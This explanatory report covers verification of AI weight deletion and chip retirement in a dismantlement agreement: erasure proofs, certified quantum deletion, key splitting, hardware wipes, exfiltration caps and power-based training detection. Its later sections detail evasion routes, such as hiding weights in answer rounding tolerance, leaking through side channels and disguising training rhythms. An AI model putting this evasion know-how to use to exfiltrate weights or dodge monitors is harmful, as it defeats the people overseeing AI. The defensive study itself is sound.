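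The method uses a graph, which is a set of points with arrows between them that never form a loop. Each point v gets a label. If arrows lead to v from the points v₁ to v_d, its label is

ℓ(v) = h(v ‖ ℓ(v₁) ‖ … ‖ ℓ(v_d))

where h is the hash function and ‖ means writing strings one after another. A point with no incoming arrows has the label h(v). In the version by Bursuc and colleagues, the verifier's short number selects which h to use, so the device can't prepare labels in advance.

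For example, suppose there are four points, with arrows from 1 and 2 to 3, and from 2 and 3 to 4. The device can compute the labels of 1 and 2 without any other labels. It needs both to compute the label of 3, and it needs those of 2 and 3 to compute the label of 4. If it has deleted the label of 3 but kept those of 1 and 2, it can recompute the missing label with one hash. If it has deleted all three, it needs three hashes to recompute the label of 3.

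Kazana uses a pebble game to describe how much memory is needed. A pebble on a point in the graph means that the point's label is in memory. A player can put a pebble on a point only when every point with an arrow to it has one, and can remove pebbles at any time. If nobody can reach the last point with fewer than S pebbles, a device needs room for roughly S labels to compute the last one. Cryptographers design graphs for which S labels would take up close to the device's full memory.

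A proof about pebbling doesn't automatically apply to real computers. De Rezende, Engström and Reyzin (2026), in *Separating the Pebbling Model from the Random Oracle Model*, show that an algorithm can be more efficient if it isn't limited to pebbling. Kazana and Bursuc and colleagues allow for this by also proving their results for other ways of computing, with somewhat weaker bounds. They still assume that the hash function is perfectly random, which real hash functions only approximate.

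*Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014) also reports that the erasure proofs known until then needed either communication proportional to the memory or computation proportional to its square. The square hardly matters for a sensor's small memory, but 500 terabytes hold about 1.6 × 10¹³ labels of 32 bytes, and the square of that is 2.4 × 10²⁶. The graph designed by Bursuc and colleagues needs much less computation. For 2ⁿ stored labels it has on the order of 2ⁿ × n² points, which for 500 terabytes means a couple of thousand hashes per label, up to a constant factor.

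### Timing instead of isolation

An erasure proof fails if the device can get outside help. If the verifier sends a short starting number, the device can simply forward it to a larger computer and pass on the reply. Earlier protocols therefore required the verifier to isolate the device, for instance by jamming its radio or putting it in a metal cage. Bursuc and colleagues instead have the verifier time the device's replies.

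In their protocol, the device first computes the labels and stores a specified set of them. The verifier doesn't time this phase, and a helper may take part. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen stored labels, one at a time, and times each answer. An honest device only has to look the label up. A cheating device that lacks the label can either ask its distant helper, though the signal's round trip takes too long, or recompute the label from what it has kept.

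The graph makes recomputing slow. Suppose that the device should hold N labels but has kept only k. In a suitable graph, at least N − k of the required labels each lie at the end of a chain of γ or more labels that the device doesn't have. It must compute these one after another, since each is an input to the next, so extra chips working in parallel don't help. If q is the number of hashes the cheat can compute before the deadline, the timing condition is

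q < γ

In other words, a cheating device cannot compute enough hashes before the deadline to recover even one missing label. Each question therefore catches it with probability at least 1 − k/N, apart from a negligible chance of a lucky guess, so the earlier sampling calculation applies again. Detecting 6 kilobytes of malicious software on a 100-kilobyte device with 99.9% confidence takes 112 rounds.

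That example assumes a cheater who never guesses. The bound for unrestricted cheaters is looser. At 500 terabytes, the labels would have to be several kilobytes long for that bound to rule out one missing terabyte. Even so, it is a large improvement. Bursuc and colleagues point out that the proof for one earlier protocol guaranteed that only a thirty-second of the memory was erased.

Timing the replies exposes a helper only if the helper is some distance away. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, proves that under standard assumptions no protocol works against a helper that may be right beside the verifier. This is a problem in a data centre, where the owner controls the next room, and it is worse for drives than for memory chips. A flash drive takes roughly 100 microseconds to fetch a block, and in that time a signal in optical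 fibre can reach a computer ten kilometres away and return. A memory chip answers in about a tenth of a microsecond, which would in principle reduce the distance to ten metres. For stored weights, inspectors would probably have to unplug the network cables and search the building, although the protocol was meant to make such isolation unnecessary.

Erasure proofs could still be useful in a dismantlement agreement. If the parties convert old chips to run the joint system, they will want to know that no old model remains on them, which an erasure proof can show. But the proof covers only one device at one moment. The owner could have copied the weights elsewhere beforehand and could reload them later.

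### Certified deletion with six qubits

The copying argument does not hold for unknown quantum states, because nobody can copy them perfectly. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) describes an encryption scheme that uses this fact to let the holder of encrypted data prove that they have given up any chance of reading it.

They compare the idea to lending out a locked safe and keeping the key. If the borrower returns the safe unopened, the lender knows that the borrower will never read the contents, even if the key later becomes public. This doesn't work with an ordinary encrypted file, because the borrower can return the file and keep a copy.

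The scheme uses qubits, the quantum version of bits. A sender can write a bit into a qubit in either of two ways, called bases. Measuring the qubit in the same basis returns the bit, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the original bit. In the example below, the sender uses one basis for data and the other for checking, and keeps secret which basis each qubit uses.

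| Qubit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's basis | data | check | data | check | check | data |
| Bit written | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result if the holder measures in the check basis | random | 0 | random | 1 | 1 | random |

Suppose the message is a single bit, 1. The sender adds the data bits, 1 + 0 + 0, and gets an odd total, which counts as 1 (an even total would count as 0). The sender uses this 1 to mask the message, flipping it from 1 to 0, and sends the masked bit with the qubits. To read the message, the holder needs the key, which shows that qubits 1, 3 and 6 carry the data. Measuring those three in the data basis gives 1, 0, 0, so the holder can undo the mask.

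To delete the message, the holder measures all six qubits in the check basis and sends the results to the sender as the certificate. The sender checks only qubits 2, 4 and 5, which should read 0, 1 and 1. The measurement also destroys the bits in qubits 1, 3 and 6, so the holder can no longer tell whether their total was odd or even. Publishing the key afterwards therefore reveals nothing about the message.

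A holder who secretly measured everything in the data basis would keep the data but would have to guess the three check bits, and would succeed one time in eight. Cleverer measurements do better than that against six qubits, so a real scheme needs many more. Broadbent and Islam also add error correction for noisy equipment, a second random mask, and a hash in place of the odd-or-even sum, so that a holder who saves a few data bits learns nothing useful. Their proof builds on an uncertainty relation for n qubits:

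H_min(X | E) + H_max(Z | Z′) ≥ n

The first term measures how unpredictable the data-basis values X remain to someone with the quantum information E. The second measures how much correction the holder's check-basis results Z′ need to match the true results Z. If the certificate is nearly perfect, the second term is close to zero, so the first must be close to n, and the data are almost entirely unpredictable to someone with E.

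The holder must produce the certificate before seeing the key, because someone who had the key and the qubits at the same time could read the message without disturbing the qubits and then produce a valid certificate.

Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs only equipment that can prepare and measure single qubits, though in practice the holder would also have to store the qubits undisturbed until deletion. It also assumes that the sender can trust its own equipment, which might not be true if rivals had bought their equipment from each other. Kundu and Tan designed a version for parties who don't trust their quantum devices, but it requires extra messages before the sender can encrypt anything.

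### A client with an ordinary computer

Until recently, the person uploading the data usually needed quantum equipment too. Kalai and Raizes (2026), in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, removed this requirement for many kinds of encryption. The person uploading the data can use an ordinary computer and send ordinary messages, and only the server they send the data to has to be quantum. A 2021 scheme had already allowed this for one kind of encryption, but it relied on an idealised hash function or on much stronger assumptions.

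The client sends the server a function whose inputs come in pairs, x₀ and x₁, that give the same output. Finding both members of a pair is infeasible without a secret called a trapdoor, which the client keeps. The server runs the function on a quantum computer, producing a state that contains both inputs at once, joined by either a plus or a minus sign. The sign masks one bit of the message. To delete the bit, the server measures the state and obtains either x₀ or x₁. The measurement destroys the sign, so the bit can no longer be read. The input obtained is the certificate of deletion, and anyone can check it by running the function on it and comparing the output with the published one.

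Kalai and Raizes also let the client check, without destroying the data, that nobody has stolen it, or retrieve the data while deleting it from the server. Their guarantee is weaker because it depends on a problem called learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. The record of ordinary messages determines the quantum state, so someone with unlimited computing power could in principle work out the state later.

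### Leased keys

Secure key leasing applies the same idea to a decryption key instead of a message. The key is a quantum state. Its holder can use it repeatedly and later delete it in exchange for a certificate, after which they can no longer decrypt messages. *Trapdoor Functions with Secure Key Leasing and Copy Protection* (Kitagawa, Nishimaki and colleagues, 2026) fixes a weakness in earlier schemes. In those schemes, a maliciously constructed message could destroy the key of anyone who tried to decrypt it, which would be an obvious way for one rival to sabotage another.

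Rivals might use leased keys to control access to updates of a joint system. A party leaving the arrangement would return its key and provide a certificate proving that it could not read later updates. But the security definition that Kitagawa and colleagues use covers only material created after the certificate, so it does not protect anything the holder decrypted during the lease and saved.

The same paper covers copy protection, which is closer to what a dismantlement agreement would need. A copy-protected program is a quantum state that its holder can run but can't turn into two working programs. Kitagawa and colleagues achieve this for certain cryptographic functions, under strong assumptions. Protecting an AI model this way would require encoding the whole model as a quantum program, which is far beyond existing hardware.

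### Why existing weights are out of reach

None of these quantum methods can verify the deletion of an existing national AI system, because its weights have already existed as ordinary data. If the owner later encrypts the weights into qubits and deletes the qubits, the certificate proves that deletion but doesn't rule out a copy made before the encryption.

Certified deletion also assumes that the sender already has the data and wants someone else to give it up, whereas in dismantlement the party that must give up the weights is the one that made them. Broadbent and Islam's guarantee covers a holder who has never had the key and the encrypted data together, but an owner who has been running the model has had the unencrypted weights all along.

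A joint successor is a more promising case, because its designers could plan for deletion from the beginning. They could encrypt the weights in the ordinary way and protect only the short key with certified deletion, so they wouldn't need to encode the whole model in qubits. For a two-terabyte model, that would take more than 1.6 × 10¹³ qubits, because Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs more than one for each bit. Running the model would remain the difficulty, since chips normally need unencrypted weights. Kalai and Raizes's method extends to fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but this type of encryption is very slow for large models.

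### Destroying the key

Key destruction works without any quantum equipment. The owner stores the weights only in encrypted form and deletes them by destroying the key. Modern keys are commonly 256 bits long, which gives about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, far too many to try. Every encrypted copy becomes useless at once, including backups the owner has forgotten.

Storage engineers already use this method. *Lethe* (2023) describes a system that can securely delete data on any storage medium, as long as it has a small, fixed amount of storage that can be securely erased. An honest owner then has to erase only a few bytes instead of terabytes, but an inspector has more trouble ruling out copies, because a 256-bit key fits on a slip of paper. *PUF ROKs* (2011), a paper on keys that a user can read only once, reports a consensus among cryptographers that algorithms alone can't produce such keys and that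 trusted hardware is needed. The paper's own design relies on tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique, so both sides of an arms control agreement would have to trust the chip.

Splitting the key between the rivals solves part of this problem. Suppose the first party picks a random share, 1011, and the second picks 0110. The key is 1101, which has a 1 wherever the two shares differ. Someone who knows only one share learns nothing about the key, because all sixteen possible keys remain equally likely. Real shares would be 256 bits long. Either party can delete the key by destroying its own share, so neither has to believe the other's certificate.

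This is the strongest cryptographic result for a deletion agreement between rivals, but it depends on two conditions. Each party must choose its own share, because an owner who generated the whole key before splitting it could keep a copy. Both parties must also be confident that the chip won't leak the key or the weights, since the complete key has to exist somewhere whenever a chip decrypts the weights. Even then, either party can shut down the joint system at any time by withholding its share. They could guard against this by making three shares, any two of which unlock the model, and giving the third to a neutral state. But then neither party could guarantee deletion by destroying only its own share, because the other two would still work.

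Cryptographic proof of deletion requires, above all, that no unencrypted copy of the weights has ever existed outside the protected hardware. Today's national systems don't meet this condition, because companies trained them in the ordinary way, with staff and servers handling unencrypted weights. A joint successor could meet it only if the parties generated the encryption key before training started and encrypted every checkpoint before it left the chips.

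## Tests of wiping AI hardware, and what is known about stray copies

An erasure proof shows that a device has overwritten its memory. Researchers have mostly tried such proofs on sensors and other small devices, but in 2026 the engineering firm Amodo tried one on AI hardware, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. It used a server with Nvidia H200 chips and a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.

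Amodo designed its wipe for data centres that stay in use. Inspectors would repeat it regularly to stop the owner from carrying a secret computation over from one period to the next, and each wipe would ideally take minutes. Parties to a dismantlement agreement would need a wipe only when they converted old hardware to run the joint system. That wipe could take longer, but they would need to be more certain that nothing was left.

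### Wiping chips and working memory

Amodo chose the protocol by Bursuc and colleagues. The device fills its memory with labels computed from a short random number, and the verifier then asks for some of them under a time limit. Sending random data to fill the memory instead would take two to three hours for a whole rack, even over a 400-gigabit link.

Even reaching all of the memory was difficult, because operating systems don't normally let programs write to physical memory directly. If a program tries to fill all of it, the system may move the program's data to disk or shut the program down. Amodo therefore built its erasing program into the core of a stripped-down Linux system that lacked even a display driver. On the Pi, the program overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of working memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. The machine crashed when the engineers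 misjudged which memory the system itself needed.

The wipe also needs a hash function that is fast on short inputs, which most hash functions are not designed for. Amodo compared several on inputs of 56 to 192 bytes and found that BLAKE3 was the only sensible choice for the H200. On the server's ordinary processor, a function based on the AES encryption standard was much faster, because such processors have built-in AES instructions. Amodo used BLAKE3 for the H200's memory and the AES function for everything else. Using two functions also makes it harder to cheat by having one processor help the other.

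The AES function may be a weak point. samdorey acknowledges that it isn't a cryptographic hash but considers it random enough for the purpose. AES output looks random to someone who doesn't have the key, but the device needs the key to compute the labels, and anyone with the key can run AES backwards. A cheating device might be able to recover a deleted label from labels it computed later, which the security proof assumes is impossible.

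Amodo corrected its first published results because they left out part of the security requirement. The device must fill its memory only with labels that take a long time to recompute, and it has to compute many temporary labels to produce them. To fill 130 gibibytes (GiB, slightly larger than gigabytes) with 32-byte labels, it has to compute 9.1 trillion labels, about 2,084 times the 4.4 billion it stores. At the measured rate of 40.9 million hashes a second, computing them takes 61 hours.

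To shorten the wipe, Amodo divided the memory into many small chunks, each with its own small graph, which greatly reduces the number of temporary labels. The chunks can't be too small, because recomputing a missing label must take longer than the time limit for an answer. Amodo assumed a limit of one millisecond, in which the processor can compute 40,900 hashes, so it built graphs in which recomputing a label takes at least 65,536 hashes. Based on the measured speeds, wiping the chips and working memory in a compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 2,565 seconds, or 43 minutes. Amodo has not run the wipe on a GB200.

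The safety margin in these figures is only a factor of 1.6, and a state might well have hardware that computes hashes that much faster than Amodo's server. But the verifier could restore the margin by shortening the one-millisecond time limit, since memory and network both respond within microseconds.

### Disks, leftovers and parts not tested

Disks took much longer to wipe than chips. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive had an advertised writing speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, but after about 12 gigabytes its fast cache was full and the speed fell to between 70 and 180. Filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours.

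That estimate is probably pessimistic. It is based on filling the drives one after another, and Amodo plans to test filling them in parallel. Data-centre drives also usually sustain much higher speeds than the drive Amodo tested. At two gigabytes a second, writing 15 terabytes would take about two hours.

The wipe has to cover everything that is connected at once, because the owner could otherwise move the data around. Suppose inspectors wipe ten connected servers one by one. The owner keeps the old model on the tenth server while the inspectors wipe the first nine, then copies it to the first and presents the tenth. Every server passes a properly run test, but the model survives. On a single machine, the verifier can prevent this by filling all memory and disks before asking for labels from random places in both. For a whole data centre, the owner would have to stop work everywhere until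 the slowest disk was full, or inspectors would have to disconnect each machine before wiping it and keep it disconnected until they had wiped the rest.

Some memory can't be wiped because the operating system, drivers and erasing program need it to run. Amodo expects to get this below one gibibyte, a thousandth of the size of a large model, so little of one could be hidden on any single machine. But a data centre with 100,000 chips has about 25,000 GB200 trays. If the gibibyte is per tray, the unwiped memory in fewer than a thousand trays could together hold a one-terabyte model. Inspectors would need to check what this memory contained, or at least keep the machines from exchanging data afterwards.

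Amodo did not wipe network switches, which also have memory. It had not yet measured how long the questioning phase takes, which depends mainly on how fast the verifier can compute the right answers. The tests show that an honest owner could wipe AI hardware in a reasonable time. Because no one tried to cheat, they provide little evidence about a state that has modified its hardware or hidden a drive in it.

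### Erasure protocols on small devices

The most systematic comparison of erasure protocols covers machines much smaller than AI hardware. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols with six hash functions on three microcontrollers, the simple chips that control household devices and sensors. A laptop about a metre away verified the erasure over Bluetooth. The table gives the shortest times for five of the protocols.

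| Protocol | F5529 chip, 2 KB | FR5994 chip, 2 KB | CC2652 chip, 8 KB | Share of memory erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik (sends random data) | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s | All, but without a formal proof |
| Dziembowski and colleagues (graph) | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s | All, if the device is isolated |
| Karvelas and Kiayias (graph) | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s | 1/32, if the device is isolated |
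| Bursuc and colleagues (sends random data) | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s | 90% |
| Bursuc and colleagues (lighter graph) | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s | 90% |

No protocol was best on every chip. Sending random data was fast on the two chips with simple Bluetooth modules but slow on the third, whose newer Bluetooth system takes longer to handle each message. The choice of hash function mattered just as much. On the CC2652, the erasing phase of Dziembowski and colleagues' protocol took 1.7 seconds with the fastest hash function and 31.5 seconds with the slowest.

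These results are weak evidence of which protocol would be fastest in a data centre, since Amodo's 130 gibibytes are about 17 million times the largest memory in the comparison. Dziembowski and colleagues' protocol would be far too slow at Amodo's scale, because its computation grows with the square of the memory.

In a data centre with 500 terabytes of storage, a 90% guarantee would also leave room for 50 terabytes of old models. Gil-Pons and colleagues used 71 timed questions for their 90% guarantee, and they consider the hundreds needed for 99% too slow for small devices. A data centre would need thousands of questions, but at a millisecond each they would take only a few seconds.

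### Destroying drives and chips

Overwriting a drive doesn't necessarily make the old data unrecoverable. Gil-Pons and colleagues say the protocols they tested aim only to clear out malicious software, whereas permanent destruction has to withstand advanced forensic methods.

Shredding drives while inspectors watch is more reliable than wiping them, because it doesn't depend on what the drive's own software reports and it destroys spare cells that overwriting with random data might miss. The pieces have to be small, since a solid-state drive stores its data on several chips about the size of a fingernail, and a coarse shredder can leave one intact. American rules for classified solid-state drives require particles of about two millimetres.

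Drives are also cheap to replace. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) assumes a price of $4 million for a rack of recent Nvidia servers, which works out to over $200,000 per tray. The drives in a tray cost perhaps a few thousand dollars.

Shredding the AI chips would delete little more than unplugging them, because their working memory loses its contents within minutes at most once the power is off. Destroying a chip permanently reduces the owner's computing power, but the parties may prefer to keep the chips for the joint system. In that case, inspectors could watch the owner cut the power and shred the drives, then use an erasure proof to check the chips before anyone loaded the new model.

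Inspectors would also want to know that a server contained no undeclared drive. They can find one by opening the server, at the cost of some downtime. Taking machines apart in a laboratory is more thorough but destroys them, and MIRI estimates that a sample of ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars each time. If a fraction p of the racks hides a drive, the probability that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is

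1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one rack in ten has a hidden drive, a random sample of ten racks has a 65% chance of including at least one. If only one rack in a thousand has one, the chance is 1%. Random teardowns can therefore deter large-scale cheating, but a single drive is enough to keep a model.

### How many copies a model leaves behind

Wiping and shredding work only on machines that the owner presents. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that verifying the deletion of model weights is an unsolved problem, and that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy even if it had. The paper comes from MIRI, which favours halting the development of more advanced AI. The conclusion supports MIRI's case for acting before anyone trains a dangerous model, but the argument is hard to fault.

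Ordinary training puts many copies of a model's weights on many chips and saves checkpoints. Barnett considers tamper-proof logs of the whole process, but they might not help, because someone could extract the weights from the hardware by a route that the logs don't cover. The developer is much better placed to do this than an outside thief. Surveillance that begins after training can also miss a copy that someone has already moved elsewhere.

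Barnett doesn't say how many copies a model leaves, but we can estimate the number roughly. During training, each weight is stored with other numbers that the training method uses, commonly taking about 16 bytes per weight in total. A trillion-weight model then takes up 16 terabytes, or the memory of 200 H100s, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s could be working on a hundred copies at once. Some designs split these numbers among chips and hold fewer complete copies.

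Checkpoints add many more copies. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Developers save checkpoints frequently so that they lose little work when a run stops. Saving one an hour would produce about 1,300 over a run of that length. Developers delete most checkpoints to save space, and no outsider witnesses the deletions.

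Deployment creates the largest number of copies. According to MIRI, a single rack of recent Nvidia servers can hold more than two copies of even the largest models in its working memory. With 72 chips to a rack, a site with 200,000 chips could hold over 5,000 copies at once. Some copies are also outside the developer's own buildings, because AI companies offer their models through cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which run them in their own data centres (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, *AI Security Priorities*, 2026).

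Copies in working memory disappear when the power goes off, so stored copies matter most for dismantlement. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte each. Amodo's test drive could therefore have held one of these models. Memory cards that hold as much are smaller than a postage stamp. The leading closed models may be larger, but their developers don't publish the sizes.

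A thief or a cheating owner could shrink the file further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that compression to about one bit per weight is feasible if the holder can retrain the model a little afterwards. At that rate, a trillion weights would take 125 gigabytes.

### Recording what leaves a site

For a model that nobody has trained yet, such as a joint successor, the parties could start monitoring before the first checkpoint exists. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests requiring developers to register every checkpoint during and after training by sending its hash to an independent body, without revealing the checkpoint itself. Inspectors would then know which checkpoints to ask for when it was time to delete them. The hashes wouldn't show how many copies of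 each checkpoint existed, so inspectors would also need a record of everything that left the building.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a device that would make this record. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world would pass through it. The device would overwrite the parts of each data packet in which a sender could hide a message, and would release packets on a fixed schedule. It would send the inspectors only a hash of the contents, and the owner would keep the data. In Cankaya's wider scheme, inspectors could later choose any hash and require the owner to enter the matching data into a sealed on-site computer, which would repeat the declared calculation and report whether the result agrees. Rivals wouldn't have to trust each other's chips, because simple glass splitters would give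 both sides the same light signal to check.

Inspectors could audit a small sample of the traffic. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the scheme, explains that after n random audits without a failure, inspectors can be 95% sure that less than 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules. With 10,000 audits a day, that limit is 0.03%.

Whether 0.03% is small enough depends on the volume of traffic. Suppose a site has 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens of text a second at four bytes per token. It sends out about 138 terabytes a day. An owner who sent pieces of the weights in place of ordinary answers could get 0.03% of that, or about 41 gigabytes, out before the audits had a 95% chance of exposing the leak. This is about 4% of a one-terabyte model, or a third of a trillion-weight model stored at one bit per weight. The audits would probably catch the owner before a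 whole model had left, provided the auditors recognised every false answer they sampled.

### Limiting what leaves a site

A cap on outgoing data limits how much can be stolen, even if nobody notices the leak. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect models against the most capable attackers, recommends enforcing the cap in hardware and setting it according to the model's size. Anthropic already caps outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

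The method depends on the model being much larger than the output the site has to send. This is realistic where a developer trains or stores a model, but not where it serves the model to many users. Every day, the site in the example sends out more than a hundred times as much data as a top open model contains. Compressing the answers would help, since text is easier to compress than weights, but a busy site would still have to rely on audits.

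A cap on the cables also doesn't cover hidden channels that bypass them. MIRI proposes to reduce these with shielding, filters, sensors and unannounced inspections. It doesn't try to stop every leak, only to keep the total down to a few kilobits a second. The time needed to leak a file is

t = 8 × S / r

where S is the size in bytes and r the rate in bits per second. A model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. At 5 kilobits a second, it would take 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds to leave the site, which is more than three years.

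| File | Size | Time at 5 kilobits a second | Time at 40 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, one byte each | 70 GB | 3.5 years | 4 hours |
| 70 billion weights, one bit each | 9 GB | 5 months | 30 minutes |
| A top open model | 1 TB | 51 years | 2.3 days |
| A trillion weights, one bit each | 125 GB | 6 years | 7 hours |

The slow rate is less reassuring for a large site. MIRI's example puts a separate barrier around every eight racks, so a site with 200,000 chips would have almost 350 groups. If each leaked 5 kilobits a second and someone collected all the pieces, a one-terabyte model would get out in less than two months. The site would need a second barrier around the whole building.

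The faster rate in the table is Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case estimate for information hidden in a model's ordinary answers. When a computer repeats a calculation, small rounding differences can change the output slightly, so an audit has to tolerate some deviation. An owner could use this tolerance to hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. On a fully used site with 200,000 chips, that adds up to 40 megabits a second. Random audits wouldn't expose the leak, because every answer would be within the tolerance.

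The remedy is to make the answers exactly repeatable, so that the audits need no tolerance for variation. Cankaya and colleagues report good progress on this. DeepSeek, for example, has published software that makes a large model's output repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

These defences would be cheap compared with the hardware they protect. MIRI estimates $35,000 to $150,000 in materials for each group of eight racks, or roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has built a prototype. Cankaya and colleagues' device still needs testing in hardware. Neither design would stop an employee from walking out with a memory card, so both depend on guards who control what people carry in and out.

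A more ambitious idea is the "secure weight module" described by Gekker and colleagues, a sealed device that would store a model and do all its computation inside, with no command for reading the weights out. They suggest that such modules could support international verification, since each party could check that a model existed only inside them. A complete module is probably several years away, and the parties would have to load the weights without leaving a copy outside. The module also couldn't prevent distillation, because its owner would still receive the model's answers.

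## Tests of whether chips have stopped training or been retired

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, but the count doesn't show what the chips are computing. Monitoring that site also doesn't reveal undeclared chips elsewhere.

### Destroyed, sealed or converted

An owner can destroy its chips, switch them off under seal, or convert them to run the joint successor.

Destruction is the easiest form of retirement to verify, because destroyed chips need no further monitoring. Inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with the baseline declaration, run a random sample to check that the chips are genuine, and watch the owner shred them all.

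Sealed chips need continuing surveillance, but the check is simple if the owner has disconnected them, because any current is then a violation. Leaving the chips idle isn't enough, because idle chips still draw power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 63 and 96 watts on an Nvidia A100 chip that was doing no work. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop the most capable states any time soon, and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will also watch the equipment. The main drawback is that sealed chips still work. A state that left the agreement could break the seals and perhaps have its computing power back within days, so sealing gives the other side little more than a warning.

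Conversion is the cheapest option for the parties but the hardest to verify. A site with 100,000 chips contains about $5.6 billion of equipment, at the $4 million a rack that MIRI assumes, and the joint successor needs chips anyway. But converted chips have power, network connections and a constant load of legitimate work, so inspectors have to distinguish permitted from forbidden computing on the same machines. A memory wipe can show that a chip started clean, but it can't show what the chip ran afterward.

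### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply should limit how much hidden work a site can do. Inspectors need to trust only their own meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how tight the limit is when the operator tries to defeat it. The energy that a chip uses over some period is

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E₀

where C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h the energy each kind takes, and E₀ the overhead, such as leakage and cooling. The meter gives only the total, E. Inspectors have no grounds for an alarm unless E is higher than honest work could explain, so the hidden work can be as large as

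C_h = [(r_max − r_min) × C_d + ΔE₀] / r_h

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead. The energy per operation varies with the numbers being multiplied. On the A100, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in the usual 16-bit format. The lowest-energy hidden operations, in an 8-bit format, used 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead was uncertain by 41 watts.

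Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. If declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, the hidden work, as a share of that same capacity, is at most the smaller of

2.14 × h + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − h)

The factor of 2 comes from the chip doing 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16, so in the worst case the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's normal capacity. This is a theoretical ceiling, but Kimpson and colleagues ran a real schedule that hid 41% without using more energy than an honest run.

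If inspectors re-run the declared work and measure the energy it uses, the ceiling on hidden work falls to 34%. This requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish. Without it, the ceiling stays near 100%. If the hidden work is also assumed to consist of realistic language-model calculations, which took about five times as much energy as the operations that used the least, the ceiling falls to 7%. Allowing only for the overhead of a chip in use lowers it to 5.9%.

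Kimpson and colleagues don't extend these figures to whole data centres. If 5.9% held for a site with 100,000 A100s, the unexplained capacity could complete a training run of GPT-4's size in about four months. A power meter alone therefore can't show that converted chips have stopped training.

### The rhythm of training

Power readings are better at showing whether chips are training than how much they are computing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving users doesn't produce this rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

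*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for the rhythm that AI training produces in a datacentre's power use. The detector divides a five-minute power record into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then searches for a path through the pieces that stays on a strong frequency, with a penalty for each jump between frequencies. A training run scores high even if its pace drifts, while random fluctuations don't form a continuous path.

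On simulated data, the detector found at least 96% of training runs from a single five-minute record, with false alarms on 1% of records without a large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. Of the eight ways Kimpson and colleagues tried to disguise the rhythm, only one worked well, and only in extreme forms. The most effective form hid training in 73% of five-minute records, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a small training experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

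These results are promising, but nobody has yet tested the detector on a real data centre, and its model of ordinary use is based on published descriptions of serving systems, not measurements. Other regular loads can trigger it. Equipment that smooths a site's power use to protect the grid can erase the signal, so the meter has to be between that equipment and the chips. An agreement could make the detector more useful by banning all training at sites that run the joint successor. If the parties trained the successor there, inspectors would have to work out which training run a rhythm came from.

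### Comparing a chip's current with its declared work

A sensor closer to the chip gives more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

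They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. An additional rule raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. Inspectors still have to anticipate the disguises or hope that the classifier generalises to new ones.

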